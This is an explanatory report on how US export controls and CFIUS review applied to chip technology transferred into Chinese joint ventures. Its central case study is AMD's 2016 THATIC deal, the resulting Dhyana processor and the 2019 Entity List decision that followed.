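# US export controls and chip technology transferred through Chinese joint ventures

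## How US law treats the transfer of chip technology

US export controls limit what companies may send to China, and since about 2018 they have centred on chips. Most of the debate has concerned finished chips and the machines that make them, but companies can also transfer chip designs. From 2016 on, American and other foreign chip companies transferred processor designs, and the engineering help needed to use them, to joint ventures they owned with Chinese partners. The American processor maker AMD set up two of these in 2016 with the investment company THATIC, and other firms made similar deals. Companies often needed no US government permit to share their designs.

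Two parts of US law bear on the transfer of chip technology through a Chinese joint venture. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them, mainly for civilian products with military uses. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. A US firm could license a processor design to a new company in China without triggering the EAR or a CFIUS review, mostly because of how the law defines its terms.

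### What changes hands

A contract to share a processor design can cover very different things. The one that transfers the least technology is the right to use an instruction set, the set of basic commands that a processor can execute. Most server and PC software is written for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors, and runs directly only on chips that execute x86 commands. Anyone can read the x86 manuals, but a new chipmaker needs permission to build a compatible chip, and that permission alone doesn't give it the knowledge to make a fast one.

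A recipient can learn a great deal from a chip's design files. The fullest form is source code for the chip's logic, which engineers can read, simulate and alter, along with the programs that test it. A weaker form is a finished block of circuitry that the recipient can place on its own chip but can hardly change. Manufacturing files contain the geometry of every layer of the chip, drawn for one factory process, and a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) needs them to start production. In 2023 BIS extended its controls to Chinese design firms that use American design software. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that observers saw this as an effort to keep those firms from sending advanced designs to foundries in places such as Taiwan.

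The engineers who built the original chip also have know-how, little of which is in the design files. They know why a block has its odd shape, which simulation results to distrust and what to try when the first chips come back faulty. They pass this on through months of meetings, emails and visits.

The contract behind these transfers is an IP license, in which one company permits another to use its patents, designs or know-how. An export license is a US government permit to send a controlled item or technology abroad. A firm can license all its IP to a Chinese partner and still break the law by emailing it controlled files without a required export license. The EAR may also allow a firm to send files that it has no contractual right to share. The EAR govern the movement of goods and information, so BIS does not regulate the signing of an IP license in itself.

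### What counts as an export

As a starting point, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) defines everything in the United States, and every US-origin item anywhere, as "subject to the EAR". An American design therefore stays under BIS jurisdiction after it reaches a server in China. But an item subject to the EAR may not need an export license, because other parts of the regulations determine when one is required.

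An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Showing technology to a foreign person inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, a Chinese engineer on a work visa who reads controlled design code in a Texas office has received an export to China. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, such as from a design office in India to Shanghai. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, such as when a joint venture in one Chinese city passes its American files to a sister company in another.

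These definitions have always covered know-how. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Important EAR terms and principles* (2014), the text in force in early 2016, a company "released" technology by discussing it, letting foreign nationals inspect equipment, or applying abroad the personal experience an engineer had gained in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rewrote the definitions that June, partly to align them with the State Department's rules on arms exports. The revision removed the clause about personal experience but kept those covering spoken and written exchanges.

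Published information falls outside the EAR. This includes material in open libraries, at public conferences and on open websites, the contents of published patents, and fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. It is excluded because an export license requirement would burden American authors without keeping anything from foreign readers, who can download the same documents. A typical processor deal includes both published and unpublished material. The instruction manuals and patents can be shared freely. A patent license alone gives permission to use information that anyone can already read, so it transfers no technology that BIS controls. The unpublished source code and the engineers' advice do not qualify for this exclusion, so the next question is whether the control list names them.

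### The control list and its thresholds

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code. In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical items. In other codes, D stands for software and E for technology, which in the EAR means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and can go to most buyers without a license.

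US export controls list items and technology separately, so a chip and the knowledge of how to design it can fall under different rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) included microprocessors in its main chip entry only if they were made from a compound semiconductor (such as gallium arsenide) and ran above 40 megahertz. Server and PC processors are made from silicon, so that entry did not cover them at any speed, though earlier versions had also controlled processors based on raw speed. A separate entry, 3E002, covered technology for designing or producing processor cores with certain vector and floating-point features. A firm could therefore be free to sell a processor to China but need an export license to teach a Chinese company how to design it. A less restrictive tier for both items and technology, with codes such as 3A991 and 3E991, mattered mainly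 for embargoed countries and military customers.

Whether the remaining items are controlled depends on performance thresholds. For computers, the main measure in 2016 was Adjusted Peak Performance, which adds up the peak rate of 64-bit floating-point calculation of each processor, weighted by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Only machines above the limit were on the list. AI chips have had their own measure since 2022. Because the industry moves quickly, a fixed limit soon covers ordinary products, so governments keep raising it. The limits come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the computer limit in 2012, with a matching change to the deemed-export terms of 3E002. It raised the limit again in September 2016, after the President had reported the new figure to Congress (BIS, 2016).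 Each increase released older machines from control, and older chips and chip technology came off the list in a similar way.

### Controls that follow the customer

An item that the list does not restrict may still need an export license because of who will receive it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* (2014) widened a restriction on microprocessors for military use and added a reference to it in the technology entries, including 3E002 and 3E991. The rule's effect on China is doubtful. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS for a time waived the export license requirement for Chinese military firms if the use was civilian.

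The Bureau of Industry and Security has published the Entity List, which names particular foreign companies, institutes and people, since February 1997. A listing adds a license requirement to those already imposed by the control list. Depending on the entry, it can cover every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods and routine technical advice, and almost none of the usual exceptions apply. According to the Bureau, officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide whom to add. They need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the party is acting against US security or foreign policy interests or may well do so. Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that they do not have to ask for public comment first.

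The timing of a listing matters greatly for a design transfer, because a listing cuts off future files, software updates and answers from American engineers but does not retrieve what the company already holds. If the listed company passes its American files to another Chinese firm, that is an in-country transfer and needs an export license. If it continues designing chips from the same files for the same purpose, it has made no export, reexport or transfer under the definitions above. BIS would struggle to determine from Washington which of these had happened, since it has had trouble inspecting even those Chinese buyers that received goods under export licenses.

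BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single exporter through an "is informed" letter, named after a phrase in the regulations. BIS tells the company that it needs an export license for certain items, or for certain items going to a certain customer, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Under the December 2024 text of BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, BIS can do this on much the same grounds as for a listing, or if there is a risk that the customer is a front for a company already on the Entity List. Only two senior officials, or someone at their direction, may give the notice. They can give it orally if a written version follows within two working days.

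Individual notices of a license requirement are older than the joint ventures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) clarified that a company that receives such a notice while goods are in transit must halt them until it has an export license. That rule concerned nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, a narrower field than the current text covers. In 2025 BIS used individual notices for ordinary commercial products. It told Nvidia to apply for an export license for its H20 chip, and it told the makers of chip-design software that they needed export licenses for sales to China. It dropped the software requirement in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. BIS can impose a requirement by notice in a day, but it can withdraw it as quickly, and the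 requirement binds only the firms that receive a notice.

### Goods made abroad with American technology

A joint venture that receives a chip design may have the chips made by a foundry outside the United States. Those chips are foreign goods, but the foreign direct product rule can bring them under the EAR. The 2014 wording defined a direct product as the "immediate product (including processes and services) produced directly by the use of" US technology or software. The rule also covers goods made in a foreign plant if the plant, or an essential machine in it, is a direct product of US technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so this second provision could apply very widely.

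The product test kept the rule narrow in 2016. Under the general version, now called the "National Security" rule, the foreign-made item had to be restricted on the control list for national security reasons, and the US technology behind it had to be of a kind that BIS releases only with written assurances from the recipient. This version therefore did not cover a silicon processor that the list did not restrict, whatever US technology had gone into it.

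BIS changed this in 2020 for a single customer, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Any firm in the world that used listed US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei came under the EAR, even if the chip was too ordinary to be on the control list. Using technology from the light tier, including 3E991, was enough to trigger the rule. BIS later added similar rules for supercomputers, advanced chips, Russia and others. By August 2026 the regulations had eleven headings for such rules, some containing several.

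Foreign technology that draws on US technology is not subject to the EAR when it goes to China if the controlled US part makes up 25 percent or less of its value and the company files a one-time report with BIS. US technology counts towards the 25 percent only if it needed an export license for China. A Chinese team that rewrites a licensed design could therefore, at least on paper, take the new version out of US jurisdiction.

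### CFIUS and the control of a US business

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2012), which dated from 2008 and still applied in 2016, CFIUS could review a deal only if the deal "could result in control of a U.S. business by a foreign person". The President could then block the deal on national security grounds.

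The rules defined control broadly. In one of their worked examples, a foreign investor had control with nine percent of the shares and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. "U.S. business" was defined more narrowly, as an entity doing business within the United States, and only to the extent of its activities there. An American company's branch office located entirely abroad did not qualify.

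Under the rules, CFIUS could review a joint venture only if one of the parties contributed a US business and the foreign partner could control that business through the venture. In one example, an American firm and a foreign partner each owned half of a joint venture and could veto important matters. CFIUS could review the venture if the American firm contributed an existing business, but not if it contributed only land and equipment. In another example, a foreign company obtained an IP license to manufacture using the technology of an American producer of armored personnel carriers. The license was not a covered transaction, but buying the whole carrier business, including its plant, customer lists, technology and staff, would have been.

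CFIUS was taking a hard line on chip purchases in these years. President Obama blocked a Chinese fund's bid for Aixtron, a German semiconductor company, in 2016, and President Trump blocked the purchase of Lattice Semiconductor in 2017. In *What Dealmakers Need to Know About CFIUS and Semiconductors* (2021), the law firm Winston & Strawn warned clients that the committee cares about older chip know-how as well as the newest, and that it stretches its powers furthest in semiconductor cases. Aixtron, for example, hardly looked American, but that case still involved the purchase of a company. Congress widened CFIUS's powers in 2018 to include some investments that fall short of control, as the Treasury set out in the Federal Register. A joint venture is still covered only if one party contributes a US business, according to a copy of the rules that CustomsMobile last checked in February 2026.

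### A design venture under both tests

In a hypothetical joint venture founded in China in 2016, the local partner contributes cash, and an American processor firm contributes an IP license, design files and a promise that its engineers will help.

Under the EAR, the files are subject to BIS jurisdiction, and sending them is an export, as is every technical conversation that follows. Whether any of this needs an export license depends on the control list. The firm normally classifies its own technology, though it may ask BIS for an official classification. It may proceed without applying for a license if the technology falls below the list's thresholds, the partner is not on the Entity List, the firm knows of no military use, and BIS has not sent a letter requiring a license. Much depends on the first condition, which the American firm can influence by leaving out or cutting down the features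 that would put a design on the list.

The new company is in China and has no American operations, so under the CFIUS rules the partner gains full or shared control of a company that was never a US business. The American parent keeps its offices, staff and customers and has only licensed some technology, which the carrier example expressly allowed. A clause in the rules let CFIUS disregard a device that the parties had adopted to avoid review, but it is hard to see how that clause would apply to an arrangement that the rules themselves described as outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

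### How far "loophole" is the right word

David Hanke, who drafted the 2018 CFIUS reform as a Senate staff member, thinks China found these gaps and deliberately used them. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Hanke 2021), he described the ventures as de facto acquisitions of an industrial capability. He wrote that Congress worried most about know-how for technologies that Commerce had already released from control, such as older generations of chips. Hanke had an interest in defending the reform, but the inconsistency he pointed to is real. CFIUS might block a Chinese buyer from acquiring a company because of its older know-how, while BIS allowed the same know-how to be transferred by contract.

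But much of this was deliberate. Hanke calls the government's approach to such ventures up to then "hands-off", which was a policy choice, though perhaps a bad one. Steinfeld, who is sceptical of the recent controls, notes that officials had historically kept export controls as narrow as they could to avoid handicapping American producers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a similar reason when it adopted new Wassenaar limits in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), saying that American firms should compete on equal terms with firms in the other member countries. Restraint also has a security argument behind it, because if only the United States restricts a technology, the customer can buy from someone else. Congress wrote into the export control law of 2018 that controls work best when several countries adopt them, and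 BIS still cites that passage. The CFIUS rules also exclude licensing deliberately, through an example written for that purpose.

The term "loophole" fits the combination of investment rules and export controls better than it fits either one alone. The President could use the CFIUS power only where other laws were inadequate, so the investment rules rested largely on the assumption that export controls would deal with technology. Under export controls, officials checked each item and each piece of information against a list, and did not restrict the older ones. Neither process included a step where an official would assess what a Chinese company could do once it had the instruction set rights, the source code and two years of help from the people who wrote it.

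## AMD's 2016 processor joint ventures with THATIC

AMD's February 2016 deal with THATIC closely matched the hypothetical venture. The Chinese side provided the money, AMD provided an IP license and engineering help, and the new companies had never been American businesses. Unusually, the partners set up two companies, which split the work on a single processor. Critics later saw the split as a way around the regulators. AMD said it had briefed those regulators before entering the ventures.

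### AMD's losses and the Chinese fee

In its *10-K* for 2016, the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator, AMD (2017) reported 2015 revenue of $3.99 billion, an operating loss of $481 million and a net loss of $660 million. It ended 2015 with $785 million in cash and about $2.2 billion of debt. AMD estimated from market prices that its long-term debt was worth about 69 cents on the dollar, so investors saw a real chance that it would not repay in full.

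*How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019), published in the Wall Street Journal, made the deal controversial. The article begins in late 2014, when Lisa Su flew to Beijing three weeks after becoming AMD's chief executive. She met industry ministry officials there, and a vice minister urged her to work with Chinese partners. AMD's shares stood at around $3 that autumn and had fallen below $2 by early 2016.

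AMD announced the license on April 21, 2016, with its quarterly results. Its shares rose 23 percent in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *AMD Revenue Hit by Weak Demand in China* (2016). The license may account for only part of the rise, because revenue was also well above Wall Street's forecasts.

AMD was to receive a $293 million fee over several years as the project met agreed milestones, and it also expected a royalty on sales of the finished chips. It recorded $88 million as income in 2016 and another $52 million in the first nine months of 2017. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* lists a further $86 million in 2018 and $60 million in the first quarter of 2019. These figures total $286 million, so AMD had booked nearly the whole fee before the Commerce Department put its partners on the Entity List in June 2019, although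 some of that total may be royalties, which AMD put in the same accounting category. *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020), a laboratory test of the resulting chips for the hardware site AnandTech, gives a lower estimate of about $200 million, which is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures.

The license income is better described as a safety net in case AMD's new processors sold badly, as Cutress and Wilson put it, than as a lifeline, as O'Keeffe and Spegele call it. The $88 million was about 2 percent of AMD's revenue in 2016, and the company still lost $497 million that year. AMD's sale of most of its packaging business to another Chinese firm, completed that April, brought in $342 million.

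### The two companies and their owners

THATIC was an investment company with several public and private Chinese owners, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences. TechNode reported in 2019 that the Commerce Department had found that Sugon, a state-backed maker of servers and supercomputers, was its majority owner. O'Keeffe and Spegele found that Sugon's website described contributing to national defense as the company's "fundamental mission" until at least December 2016, though Sugon also made civilian computers.

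AMD and THATIC formed two companies. Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology (HMC) held the licensed designs and arranged manufacture, and Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design adapted the chips for Chinese customers and sold them. The press usually calls the design company Hygon, a name THATIC has since adopted.

AMD said in its annual report only that it held a majority of one company and a minority of the other. The usual percentages come from the trade press. Cutress and Wilson give AMD 51 percent of HMC and 30 percent of the design company, with THATIC holding the rest, and these figures fit AMD's description. Some other published figures do not fit it. TechNode cited a company filing that gave AMD 51 percent of Hygon, then noted that more recent reports put the stake at 30 percent. Cutress and Wilson also wrote that AMD owned at least 51 percent of THATIC itself. That must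 be a mistake, since AMD called THATIC a third party in its annual report and Sugon could not have held a majority at the same time.

AMD put no cash into either joint venture. It contributed patents in return for its shares, and THATIC was responsible for all initial and later financing. AMD also promised engineering and technical support while the partners developed their products, so the deal included know-how as well as designs.

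A company normally includes a majority-owned subsidiary in its own accounts, but AMD left HMC out. It reasoned that it lacked "unilateral power" to direct the development, manufacture or sale of the ventures' products, and that the ventures depended on THATIC's money. O'Keeffe and Spegele describe HMC as a company that AMD controlled. Both descriptions could be accurate if AMD could block decisions at HMC but could not run the business alone. Such a veto would help AMD protect its design but would give it much less say over what its partner built with the chips, or for whom.

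### One processor's path

The licensed design was Zen, the processor core that AMD released in 2017 in its Ryzen desktop chips and EPYC server chips. The Chinese version was called Dhyana. Cutress and Wilson pieced together how it came about from published reports and what an AMD spokesman told them.

AMD licensed the design of a single core to HMC, with suggested layouts for a complete chip. HMC then sent the design company a floorplan, a map of where each block of circuitry sits on the chip, but not the source code for the chip's logic. The design company studied the floorplan and asked for changes. AMD engineers working at HMC approved or rejected each request, and HMC built the approved changes into the design.

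When the design was final, the design company ordered the silicon from HMC. HMC had it made by GlobalFoundries, the foundry AMD had created from its own factories in 2009. HMC then sold the finished silicon to the design company, which packaged it in China and sold the processors to server makers such as Sugon. The first processors reached the Chinese market in 2018.

A Chinese-controlled company could therefore sell a high-performance x86 processor as a Chinese product without holding the source code. Stewart Randall, a consultant to Western technology firms in East Asia, argued in TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) that this was the whole purpose, because Sugon wanted to tell the government it was buying domestic chips while still using AMD's. He wrote that "no IP really changed hands" and that even a stolen design would be of little use, because AMD had designed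 the chip for one GlobalFoundries process and a Chinese foundry would have had to make it on an older one, probably with many faults.

Randall's point about manufacturing was strong in 2019. His claim about IP goes too far, because AMD itself reported licensing IP to the ventures, contributing patents and promising technical help. The floorplan arrangement also withheld the source code only from the design company. HMC was a Chinese company too, and someone there had to build the approved changes into the design, which is hard to do without the code. Cutress and Wilson report that AMD engineers and executives were involved at HMC, but they don't report who else worked there or what those people could access on their computers, and the protection depended heavily on such details.

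AMD's account of its Chinese partners' role shifted from emphasizing their own design work in 2018 to emphasizing the limits of their abilities in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware's *China Finds Zen*, AMD's position in 2018 was that it did not sell the partners final chip designs but let them design their own processors for the Chinese server market. A year later, CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations* quoted a spokesperson calling it "a gross oversimplification" to think AMD had given China the ability to design x86 chips. Both statements can be true if the partners designed their own chips around a ready-made core.

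### The Intel patents and the 51 percent stake

AMD's control over x86 was limited. Intel holds patents on the instruction set and has little interest in new competitors, but its own chips use AMD's 64-bit version. Because each company needs the other's patents, they license them to each other. Cutress and Wilson write that the Chinese deal did not breach any of these agreements, though they do not explain why.

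The ownership shares may explain this arrangement. Patent agreements between large companies often cover each side's majority-owned subsidiaries and bar either side from passing the rights to anyone else. If AMD's agreement with Intel works this way, HMC could have x86 chips made under AMD's rights because AMD owned 51 percent of it, but the design company could not because AMD owned only 30 percent.

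The way the chips were sold fits this reading. HMC ordered the silicon and sold the finished pieces to the design company. Under US patent law, once an authorized seller has sold a patented item, the patent holder can no longer control what the buyer does with it. The design company could therefore package and resell the chips without a patent license from Intel.

This remains an inference. AMD did not mention Intel in its annual report's description of the ventures, and it told the Journal only that it had chosen the structure for business and technological reasons and to comply with regulations. Randall's rival explanation is that the US government had no objections because AMD owned 51 percent of HMC. That is unlikely to be the legal reason. Under the EAR, sending technology to a company in China is an export even if the sender owns most of that company. For CFIUS, HMC was not a US business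 whatever AMD's share. AMD may also simply have wanted its designs in a company where it could outvote its partner.

### What the agencies did

AMD says it began briefing the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and several other agencies in 2015. Officials were already worried about Chinese supercomputers, and that year the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling Xeon server processors to a supercomputer facility in China. Sugon and THATIC were not yet on the Entity List, so whether AMD's proposal could proceed depended mainly on the technology itself.

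Commerce then told AMD that the proposed technology was "not restricted or otherwise prohibited from being transferred", in the words of a June 2019 statement by AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin. He said Commerce gave this answer before the ventures were formed and before any technology was transferred. He did not say whether the answer was a formal classification or something less formal, or exactly what AMD had shown the officials.

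Shortly before AMD announced the deal, according to O'Keeffe and Spegele, Pentagon officials learned that the venture partners had given a presentation in China promoting it as a way to make the country a leader in processors. The officials began looking for ways to undo the deal. They questioned AMD's representatives and repeatedly pressed them to submit it to CFIUS. AMD refused, arguing that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over this type of joint venture and that the technology was not state of the art. The Pentagon found the second argument hard to believe because of the partners' presentation.

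The Treasury, which had the last word on CFIUS's jurisdiction, agreed with AMD. It probably could not have decided otherwise under the CFIUS rules of the time. The disagreement between AMD and the Pentagon continued into the first months of the Trump administration.

In June 2017, after a series of inquiries into whether AMD had complied with export controls, Commerce sent the company an "is informed" letter. O'Keeffe and Spegele describe it as a warning that officials suspected the deal of violating export controls, and AMD answered that it was following all the rules. The description is slightly odd, because such a letter normally imposes an export license requirement. The Journal's article does not identify any items or say whether AMD then had to apply for an export license. The project continued, and in 2018 chips reached the market and AMD recorded $86 million of license income.

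By mid-2017 the dispute had reached the White House, where Robert Spalding, a retired Air Force general who then served on the National Security Council, discussed with other agencies how to stop the deal. He later said that AMD had used the letter of the law to violate its spirit. A bill introduced that November would have given CFIUS power over some overseas joint ventures, but Congress dropped the provision before the law passed in August 2018.

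The Pentagon itself then submitted the deal to CFIUS, although the Treasury had already said that it fell outside the committee's jurisdiction. CFIUS had seldom reviewed a deal without the cooperation of at least one party. While the filing was pending, Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, criticized the deal in front of industry executives, and AMD hired Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm staffed by former security officials, to help resolve the dispute. Commerce ended the dispute on June 21, 2019 by adding Sugon, THATIC and both ventures to the Entity List.

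### The control list in 2016

O'Keeffe and Spegele report that AMD needed no export license because it had removed the parts of the chip that would have required one, such as encryption. Part of this claim can be checked against the control list, which did not cover silicon server processors as goods. Any restriction therefore had to come from the list's entries on technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote several of those entries on September 20, 2016, seven months after AMD and THATIC formed the ventures.

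| Entry | What it covered | Before September 20, 2016 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3E002, vector units | Technology for cores with a vector unit | No minimum length for vector registers | Only registers of at least 32 elements |
| 3E002, exemption for multimedia extensions | Technology outside the control | Digital signal processors only | All processor cores, including x86 |
| 4E001 | Technology for computers above a set speed | 1.0 weighted teraflops | 6.0 weighted teraflops |
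| 4A003 | Computers above a set speed | 8.0 weighted teraflops | 12.5 weighted teraflops |
| 5E002 | Encryption technology | Controlled | Controlled |

The computer entries probably did not matter for an individual server. Weighted teraflops measure trillions of 64-bit calculations per second, multiplied by 0.3 for ordinary processors. A Zen core can do at most eight of these calculations per cycle, so a server with two 32-core chips running at a generous 3 gigahertz can do 64 × 8 × 3 billion, or about 1.5 trillion, per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.46 weighted teraflops, less than half of even the older, stricter limit for technology. A supercomputer that joins many such servers can exceed the limits, but AMD was licensing a processor.

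The entry for processor cores, 3E002, was the more serious obstacle. Multimedia extensions are groups of instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once, and x86 processors have had them since the 1990s. Until September 2016, the exemption for these extensions did not cover x86. An x86 core with strong multimedia extensions could therefore come under the entry, which also set limits on floating-point calculation. Commerce answered AMD under this older text, so either AMD had proposed a core that stayed within the limits, or officials interpreted the limits as not applying to it.

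The September rule removed much of the difficulty. It extended the exemption to all processor cores. It also narrowed the definition of a vector unit to registers of at least 32 elements, to separate ordinary chips from traditional supercomputers. A vector register in a Zen core holds at most eight 32-bit numbers. The Bureau said it widened the exemption because other processors use the same extensions. The timing was convenient for AMD, but there is no sign that the Bureau had AMD in mind.

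Encryption remained subject to export controls throughout. Technology for developing or producing controlled encryption products required an export license for every country except Canada, unless an exception applied. Mass-market goods and software could be exempt, but the rule released them under codes for goods and software and did not mention technology. AMD could therefore have been free to sell a chip with an encryption unit in China but still have needed a license to transfer the unit's design. Leaving the unit out was an obvious way to avoid that requirement.

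### What the laboratory found

Cutress and Wilson's test is the best public evidence of what AMD removed. They obtained two machines, apparently old engineering samples from a dissolved American subsidiary of Hygon or Sugon. One had a single 8-core Dhyana chip, and the other was a Sugon server with two 32-core chips. Cutress tested both remotely from London while they ran in Wilson's laboratory in Kentucky.

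The core had the same basic layout as the original Zen, including the caches, address-lookup tables and assignment of work to execution units. It ran whole-number calculations about as fast, but floating-point work was slower. Dhyana could start one addition, multiplication or comparison per cycle, compared with two on an EPYC chip. Logical operations and data moves fell from four per cycle to two, and division and square roots no longer overlapped with one another. In ordinary benchmarks, the 8-core chip performed between AMD's 6-core and 8-core desktop models. The server was often slower than a single desktop Ryzen, though the testers had to run it with half its memory channels.

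The chips had no hardware support for AES, the standard American encryption method, or for the hashing instructions found in Zen. A feature that encrypts the memory of virtual machines used the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 in place of Western ones. Linux developers' notes record successful tests of the same Chinese algorithms on AMD's own EPYC chips, which suggests that switching algorithms needed new firmware or software rather than new silicon.

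Earlier reports had described the chips as near copies. Feldman (2018) wrote in *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs* that Dhyana was said to be essentially identical to EPYC apart from two identification numbers stored in the chip, and Tom's Hardware reported the same from the Linux code. The laboratory results do not really contradict the Linux developers, because the operating system code that starts and manages a processor can be the same for two chips even if one of them multiplies at half the speed.

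So AMD, or HMC under its supervision, did remove or weaken features, and the missing AES unit directly supports the Journal's account. The slower floating-point instructions are harder to interpret. They include the multimedia extensions that 3E002 could cover until September 2016, and halving a core's results per cycle is a natural way to bring it under a limit based on that number. Cutress and Wilson guessed that officials told AMD to slow these instructions down. AMD would not explain the changes, and told them only that it might confirm or deny what they found. Cutress and Wilson also suspected that the slowdown was in microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out its commands. If they were right, a later revision could have reversed some of the slowdown without a new core.

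Two other oddities may not be significant. The newer vector instructions, AVX and AVX2, were disabled on both machines, which the testers attributed to a firmware bug. The server chip also took ten times as long as a desktop Zen chip to produce a random-number seed, but some of AMD's ordinary Ryzen chips show the same delay.

If AMD cut the chip's floating-point speed to satisfy the control list, it reduced the kind of performance that matters most to supercomputers. That may have mattered less than it seems, because many supercomputers leave most floating-point work to accelerators. AMD, for example, was supplying both EPYC processors and graphics chips for Frontier, an American supercomputer then in development. The cuts also left most of the core's design intact, including its caches and integer performance, and a Chinese team could learn just as much from those parts as it could from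 them in an unmodified chip.

### The Journal's account and AMD's reply

O'Keeffe and Spegele published their article on June 27, 2019, six days after the listing. They relied on company filings and interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, as well as chip executives and lawyers. AMD replied the same day that the article contained factual errors and omissions. The Journal told Fortune that it stood by its reporting. Fortune also quoted Patrick Moorhead, an industry consultant and former AMD employee, who called AMD's legal department the most conservative he had ever worked with.

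The accounts of AMD and the Journal conflict most sharply over whether any agency objected. AMD said it had received no objections "whatsoever from any agency" to the formation of the ventures or the transfer of technology. The Journal described Pentagon officials trying for years to undo the deal. Both may be right about the formation of the ventures. AMD signed in February 2016 and announced the license in April, and the Pentagon may have learned of the partners' presentation only between those dates. AMD's claim about the transfer is harder to accept. If Commerce sent the letter of June 2017, at least one agency had objected while AMD was still helping its partners. AMD's statement mentions neither the letter nor the Pentagon's requests for a CFIUS filing. AMD may have meant the statement to cover only the period before the ventures began, but its wording is much broader.

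Current and former security officials told the Journal that AMD had created two linked companies to sidestep regulation. This charge has little legal support, because a single joint venture in China would also have been outside CFIUS's jurisdiction and subject to the same Commerce control list. Removing the features is a better example of designing around the rules, although the rules allow it. Companies can see from a control list's technical limits what they may send, and AMD says it asked Commerce before sending anything.

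AMD also argued that the technology was slower than other processors on sale at the time, and its spokesperson told CRN that it was slower than first-generation EPYC. The laboratory results confirm this. But AMD was comparing it with chips that Chinese customers could buy, and they would learn little about chip design from buying one. O'Keeffe and Spegele's concern was that Chinese firms could not yet design processors at this level, and how the chip compared with Intel's products has little bearing on that.

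AMD's spokesperson said the contracts limited sales of the processors to certain markets, which did not include the military. When it listed Sugon, Commerce wrote that the company had publicly acknowledged various military uses and users of its high-performance computers. TechNode, citing Commerce, added that Sugon had put Dhyana processors in supercomputers that the Chinese military used. The effectiveness of a contractual limit like AMD's depends on how well the seller can track where the computers go. AMD owned 30 percent of the company that sold the chips and had no known stake in Sugon.

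AMD's filings confirm the main commercial terms of the deal: the fee, the royalty, the promise of technical support and the division into a majority and a minority stake. The control list makes Commerce's reported answer plausible, at least for a core without encryption and with limited floating-point speed. The official correspondence is harder to confirm, because AMD did not publish Commerce's answer with its statement and the June 2017 letter is known from the Journal's sources. A public records request might have helped, but Reynolds (2019), in *Email Records Regarding the Wall Street Journal's Coverage of AMD's Joint Venture*, asked BIS only for emails from 2019, long after both documents were written.

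The two sides also disagreed about how much the Chinese engineers had learned. AMD said it had licensed one generation of processor core, with protections that made it impractical to reverse engineer the core or develop later generations from it. Su had said before the listing that AMD was not licensing newer designs to the venture. The Journal reported that China had gained significant know-how, though experts doubted that the partners could develop future generations without American technology. Sun Ninghui, who headed the computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and worked closely with Sugon, had compared the plan in a government-run newspaper with China's high-speed trains, for which the country had imported foreign technology, absorbed it and then built on it.

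## The 2019 Entity List decision and what Hygon did afterwards

Sun's plan could work only if Chinese engineers learned enough before AMD's help ended. It ended in June 2019, about three years into the deal, when the US government put AMD's partners on the Entity List. Sugon was already selling machines with the first processor, and another customer received samples of a second processor that month.

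### The rule of June 24, 2019

BIS announced its decision on Friday, June 21, and published the rule in the Federal Register (2019) the following Monday. It added five Chinese organizations to the Entity List. Four of them were involved in the AMD deal: the server maker Sugon, its affiliate THATIC (which BIS called Higon), the design company, and HMC. The fifth was the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, owned by a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff.

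BIS gave two main grounds for the listings. It wrote that Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the National University of Defense Technology were leading China's work on exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations per second, and that Sugon had acknowledged having military users. BIS had already listed the university in 2015 for using American processors in supercomputers that officials believed were helping to simulate nuclear explosions. The university had since bought goods under another name at four other addresses, so BIS added the name and addresses to its entry.

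BIS listed THATIC and the two ventures because of who owned them, and did not accuse them of any military work of their own. According to BIS, Sugon was the majority owner of THATIC, which in turn was the majority owner of the design company and had a substantial share of HMC through a second joint venture. BIS concluded that all three companies "pose a significant risk" of involvement in activities against US interests. It did not mention AMD in the rule, although AMD owned 51 percent of HMC. From that Monday, AMD needed an export license to email HMC any file subject to the EAR, even one that was otherwise uncontrolled.

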